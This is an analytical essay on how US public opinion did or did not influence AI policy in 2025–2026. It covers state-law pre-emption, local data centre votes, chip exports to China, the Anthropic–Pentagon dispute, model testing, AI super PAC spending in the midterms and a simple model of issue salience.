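Anthropic also put each person's answers into its own economic model. According to Park, the public's median answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the staff's median answers implied 17.1%. Few respondents would have given such numbers themselves. Normal growth is around 2% to 3% a year, so even the public's answers imply a boom that most Americans probably don't expect.

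The survey suggests why a policy debate might go badly. If company staff expect far faster change than voters do, each side may find the other's sense of urgency baffling. But the survey does not measure a gap in policy preferences, because two people who both expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may disagree completely about whether to slow AI down. Many of the company's employees also have little personal influence on policy.

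*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) has a similar limit. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts, skilled forecasters and the general public. Officials might consult some of them, but the survey asks what will happen with AI, not what the government should do about it.

### The missing survey of security elites

Surveys of AI experts are a poor guide to the views of security officials. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and found that the researchers had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest and overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 survey of the American public by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the US military was among the most trusted developers of AI. Military officers presumably trust their own institution more than computer scientists do. On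 military AI, officers could therefore differ from the public in the opposite direction from AI experts.

No well-known survey appears to have put the same questions about AI policy to congressional staff, military officers and foreign policy experts and to a matching sample of the public. Researchers have surveyed state and local officials, but those officials don't control chip exports or weapons. The size and direction of the gap between elite and public preferences on AI and national security are therefore unknown.

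The Chicago Council's method would suit AI regulation well. A useful survey would ask elites and the public identically worded questions about required tests before a model's release, government power to block a release, chip exports to China, autonomous weapons, and slowing AI development if China agreed to do the same. Mentioning competition with China to a random half of each group would show whether it changes officials' views more than voters'. The effect might be larger among officials, who think about China every day, or smaller, because they already have the competition in mind.

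The leaders should then estimate what share of the public favours each policy, and what share would still favour it if China refused to follow. Accurate polling might be enough to change the positions of officials who misread voters, but officials who knowingly disagree with voters might change only under electoral pressure.

Such a survey need not be very large. With 300 leaders and 1,000 adults, and a design effect of 1.7 for the public sample, the margin of error on a preference gap would be about seven points. That would be enough to detect a ten-point gap, but 300 leaders would be too few to compare officers with congressional staff. Recruiting the leaders would be the difficult part. At the 2018 response rate of 9%, researchers would have to invite about 3,300, and the officials with the most say over AI would probably be the hardest to reach.

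## Public opinion in US decisions on AI, 2025 and 2026

Even without surveys of security officials, researchers can compare public opinion with the decisions officials have made about AI since early 2025. The public mostly got its way on state AI laws and local data centres. The president and his advisers made the main decisions on chip exports, the military's dispute with Anthropic and the testing of new models, and there is little sign that public opinion affected those decisions. Elites disagreed about all of these issues, often with members of their own party.

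### State AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. Many observers saw the moratorium as a win for AI firms, which had feared that state rules would slow the technology. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

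That April, Eichen and colleagues had found that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Senate did roughly what majorities in both parties seemed to want. But the poll didn't cover who should regulate, and someone could want strict rules and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones.

The researchers don't claim that public opinion caused the vote. The governors' influence explains it at least as well, because the clause would have weakened their states' powers and they could press their own senators. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the clause, represented Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Few voters could have followed a funding condition in a bill that was mostly about taxes.

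Senators also agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed and he had clearly lost.

Trump then turned to executive power, signing an order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. There is no sign that public support for pre-emption had grown by then, but the order didn't need a vote in Congress. It achieved less than a law would have, because a president can't repeal state laws by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then.

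In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made another attempt to pre-empt state AI laws with a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which pre-emption was the least popular proposal, took place six days after the draft appeared, so it can't have prompted the rejection. Democrats may still have guessed what voters would think, but the visible outside pressure came from organised groups.

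### Local data centres

Voters settled some disputes over data centres directly. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that communities in ten states voted on 41 measures on 3 November 2026, and that voters sided against data centres on all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville and Piqua, both in Ohio, banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury, also in Ohio, banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

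Where these measures were binding, public opinion directly determined policy. Some, including several in Illinois and one in New Jersey, were only advisory, so local officials could ignore the results.

Communities tend to hold such votes when residents are already angry about a project, so 40 defeats out of 41 is a poor estimate of national opinion. Polls that weren't limited to these communities also found large majorities. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year.

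Candidates responded to public opposition to data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas the Democrat James Talarico called for an end to data centres' sales tax exemption, which researchers expect to cost the state close to $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, urged the incumbent to impose a moratorium until legislators could meet. Both won. Their promises show that politicians expected voters to care, but neither had yet taken office, and the promises may not become law.

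### Chip exports to China

The public broadly supports keeping advanced AI out of adversaries' hands, and Republicans support export controls somewhat more than Democrats do. Yet a Republican administration loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would take a quarter of the revenue from those sales.

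Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, describes how members of Congress responded in early 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations" and promoted a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, backed a bill requiring some chips to have a mechanism that verifies their location, to make them harder to smuggle.

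Everyone in this dispute claimed to want to beat China. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Mollenkamp that some people want to stop China from developing the technology, while others want it to depend on American products. Voters who tell pollsters that the United States should control exports have not chosen between these strategies, and probably have no view on whether the H200 is too powerful to sell. Officials can therefore loosen controls without clearly defying the public.

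The legislators Mollenkamp quotes also cited the race with China rather than what voters wanted. This is only weak evidence that public opinion didn't matter to them, since members of Congress rarely admit to following polls on a security issue. But the decision lay mainly with the executive branch, the details were technical, and the company with the most to gain had access to the president, all of which made public influence less likely.

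### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was much easier to understand. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to lift them, officials threatened to penalise the company or use emergency laws to force it to comply.

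On 25 February 2026, shortly after the threats were made, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the think tank ITIF. The table shows some of the results from Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
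| Companies have a responsibility to limit how others use their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies should be free to restrict how the military uses their technology | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (only people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

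Republicans and Democrats agreed in principle that humans should control lethal force, but they agreed less as the questions came closer to the actual decision. Among Republicans, 54% supported using emergency laws to force companies to comply. The word "bipartisan" in the memo's title fits the first two rows of the table but not the last two.

The 50% in the final row covers only people who were aware of the dispute. In the whole sample, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it. If the other 44% counted as aware, only about 22% of all adults knew about the dispute and thought the government was overreaching. Aware Republicans leaned slightly the other way, with 44% calling a penalty necessary for national security. But if there were about 300 of them, the margin of error on that five-point lead would be around ten points. The memo's closing list gives different figures, 47%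 for overreach and 29% for necessary, without stating whether they cover all respondents.

The wording probably helped Anthropic as well. The question about companies' freedom to set restrictions mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that make restrictions sound most reasonable. The alternative was to give the military "full access". Respondents might have been less sympathetic to a company that refused to help with logistics. The poll still has some value, but its results suited a sponsor that tends to side with technology companies against government control.

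Two days after the poll, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Congress didn't vote on either step, and there is no sign that polls influenced them. The public had barely had time to form an opinion. Neither side was an obvious representative of the public, since only 14% of respondents most trusted the military to make decisions about AI, and another 14% most trusted AI companies.

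### Testing models before release

Polls show broader agreement on testing than on any other AI security issue, but that agreement did not keep federal testing requirements in place. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Public opinion had barely changed. The Program for Public Consultation's surveys before and after the revocation found that about four in five people favoured testing AI used for important decisions. The policy changed because a new president took office, and voters had chosen him mostly for reasons unrelated to AI testing.

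The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would have brought back some oversight by requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times. It would also have frozen state laws for three years, so a legislator who wanted the audits had to accept pre-emption. Pollsters usually ask about one policy at a time, but a very popular rule can fail in Congress because its sponsors have tied it to an unpopular one.

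In the September accord, companies promised internal controls and external auditors. This was close to what the public said it wanted, except that no law required it. Trump may have agreed to the accord partly because an election was five weeks away. He may equally have wanted to satisfy the executives who were calling for a slowdown, or to avoid legislation. The public may have influenced the subject of the policy and companies its form, but this is hard to judge from outside the negotiations.

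### The dispute over pace

The debate that began in September 2026 divided people who normally agree. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Trump objected that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

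David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" deserves a serious answer, because Anthropic could gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. Amodei aimed his plan at the few companies building the most advanced models, which can all afford auditors, so it would not burden an ordinary start-up. It could still make it harder for a newcomer to start building such models. Sacks's argument also concerns Amodei's motives more than the plan's effects, and a rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit the public.

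Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticised the bill as too broad, and reported that in November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

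Amodei's position is probably closer to the typical American's than Trump's or Sanders's, because slowing down was the most common answer in Quinnipiac's September poll, well ahead of stopping.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | AI firms, Cruz (Republican) | 17 Republican governors, state officials of both parties | Senate removed it |
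| Three-year freeze on state laws, with audits of AI companies | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | House Democrats, unions, consumer groups | No law |
| Tighter controls on AI chips | Meeks (Democrat), Mast (Republican) | Trump (Republican), Nvidia | Trump allowed some sales |
| Slower AI development | Amodei, Altman, Sanders (independent), Hakeem Jeffries (Democrat) | Trump (Republican), Sacks | Voluntary accord |

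Party predicts some of these positions, especially on pace, but is a poor guide to the table as a whole. Company doesn't predict them much better. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. Yet he and his wife are among the largest donors to a campaign network that supports light regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

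### How far these cases can be trusted

These few cases became prominent because people fought over them, so they are not a random sample of decisions about AI. Officials also make many decisions that get little attention, such as which models an agency buys, and the public may have even less influence over those.

The cases seem to fit the theory that the public has more influence on domestic policy than on security policy. But the domestic and security cases also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. The Senate or local voters decided the domestic cases, while the president decided most of the security ones. Data centres are also more visible to the public than chip export licences. Pre-emption failed in the Senate and then partly advanced by executive order, which hints that the decision-maker matters even when the policy is the same. A better test would use AI security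 issues that Congress had to vote on, but there have been few.

The lack of a record also leaves it unclear whether public opinion mattered. Officials seldom write down that they changed a policy because of a poll, and they may drop an unpopular idea before anyone outside government hears of it. Historians know how much John F. Kennedy worried about public opinion during the Cuban missile crisis largely because recordings and notes of his meetings later became public. Comparable evidence about the accord or the chip decision may not appear for decades.

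### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most voters were focused on issues other than AI in 2026. Pew reported that 84% of registered voters in October said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list of voters' concerns (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Voters in both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran (Associated Press, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

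Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of these staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and 6% chose AI and data centres, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. These beliefs may explain what Congress did better than voters' true priorities do, because a legislator who thinks nobody will vote based on AI has little reason to act on it.

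Exit polls in November gave a different impression. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can put only three in a top three. Data centres are also only one part of AI policy, and the exit poll doesn't show that voters cared as much about model testing or chip exports.

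The issue probably also became more important to voters during the campaign. In the spring the political scientist Dan Cassino told Mollenkamp that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety, and he expected AI to matter mostly through energy prices. By the autumn Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, had made data centres a central part of his campaign and was calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". If staff still believed their spring estimate by then, they were probably underestimating how much the issue mattered to voters.

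Neither party had won voters' trust on AI. Mollenkamp cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March in which 33% said neither party would handle AI well, 20% favoured the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Despite a summer of argument, the AP-NORC poll in September found almost the same split.

### Campaign money and the midterms

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, while super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The more widely quoted figure of $250 million, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), also includes the cryptocurrency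 industry, which spent about twice as much as AI groups did.

Two networks dominated political spending on AI. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

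Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could hardly have used the race to choose between more and less regulation.

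Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most to support the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate seat to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent $4.8 million on Graham by Stan's count, while White puts AI money in the race at nearly $4.1 million. Public First had mixed results. It spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $960,000 in a primary for an Alabama Republican who then lost in November.

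The broader swing to the Democrats explains these results more simply than anger about AI does, since most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network backed them. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. In Ohio, Brown's attacks on data centres may have helped him, but he was also running in a good year for Democrats.

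The high win rates that super PACs claim are not informative either. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups spread small sums among candidates who were almost certain to win. Their main network claimed a win rate of about 92%, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. According to Stan, Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

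Such donations can still buy influence when they don't change election results, because safe incumbents remember who helped them and vulnerable ones fear becoming the next target. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from that fear, which weakens when the industry loses races. The AI groups seem to have learned a similar lesson. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Public hostility had therefore affected how the industry campaigned, even where the law stayed the same.

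### Why officials can act against a broad majority

A large majority for a policy can be electorally weak if few of its members would change their vote over it. Suppose a share F of voters favours a rule and a fraction f of them would switch their vote to whichever candidate supports it. A share A is against, and a fraction a of those would switch to whoever opposes it. The net share of voters that a candidate gains by supporting the rule is then

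F × f − A × a

Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of voters favour a testing law, but only 1% of them would switch their vote to a candidate for supporting it. The candidate would gain 0.7% of voters. If 20% oppose the law and 5% of them would switch away from the candidate, perhaps because they work in the industry or fear for their investments, the candidate would lose 1%. Supporting a law that voters favour by 70 to 20 would then lose the candidate more votes than it gained. A politician who knows only the size of the majority therefore doesn't know how many votes they would lose by ignoring it.

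The fraction f depends both on how much voters care and on whether they see a difference between the candidates. If 10% of a rule's supporters care enough to switch but only a fifth of those can tell which candidate supports it, f is 2%. A third of voters trusted neither party on AI, so the lack of a perceived difference may limit the public's influence as much as low salience does.

Party loyalty reduces f further. In the CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so their party could disappoint them on that issue and keep their votes. A Republican legislator who defied Trump over AI, however, could lose an endorsement or face a primary challenger, which made the insiders' threats more credible than the voters'.

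Politicians can't count on the public continuing to care little about AI, because an accident, a wave of job losses or higher electricity bills could change that. This gives officials some reason to act early, or at least to appear to, and a voluntary accord is one easy way to do that.

Ballot measures let voters decide an issue separately from party and their other concerns. In several Ohio towns, a loyal Republican could vote for Husted and for a ban on data centres on the same day. But a voter who wants the government to test AI models before release has to choose between candidates who also differ on prices, immigration and Iran.
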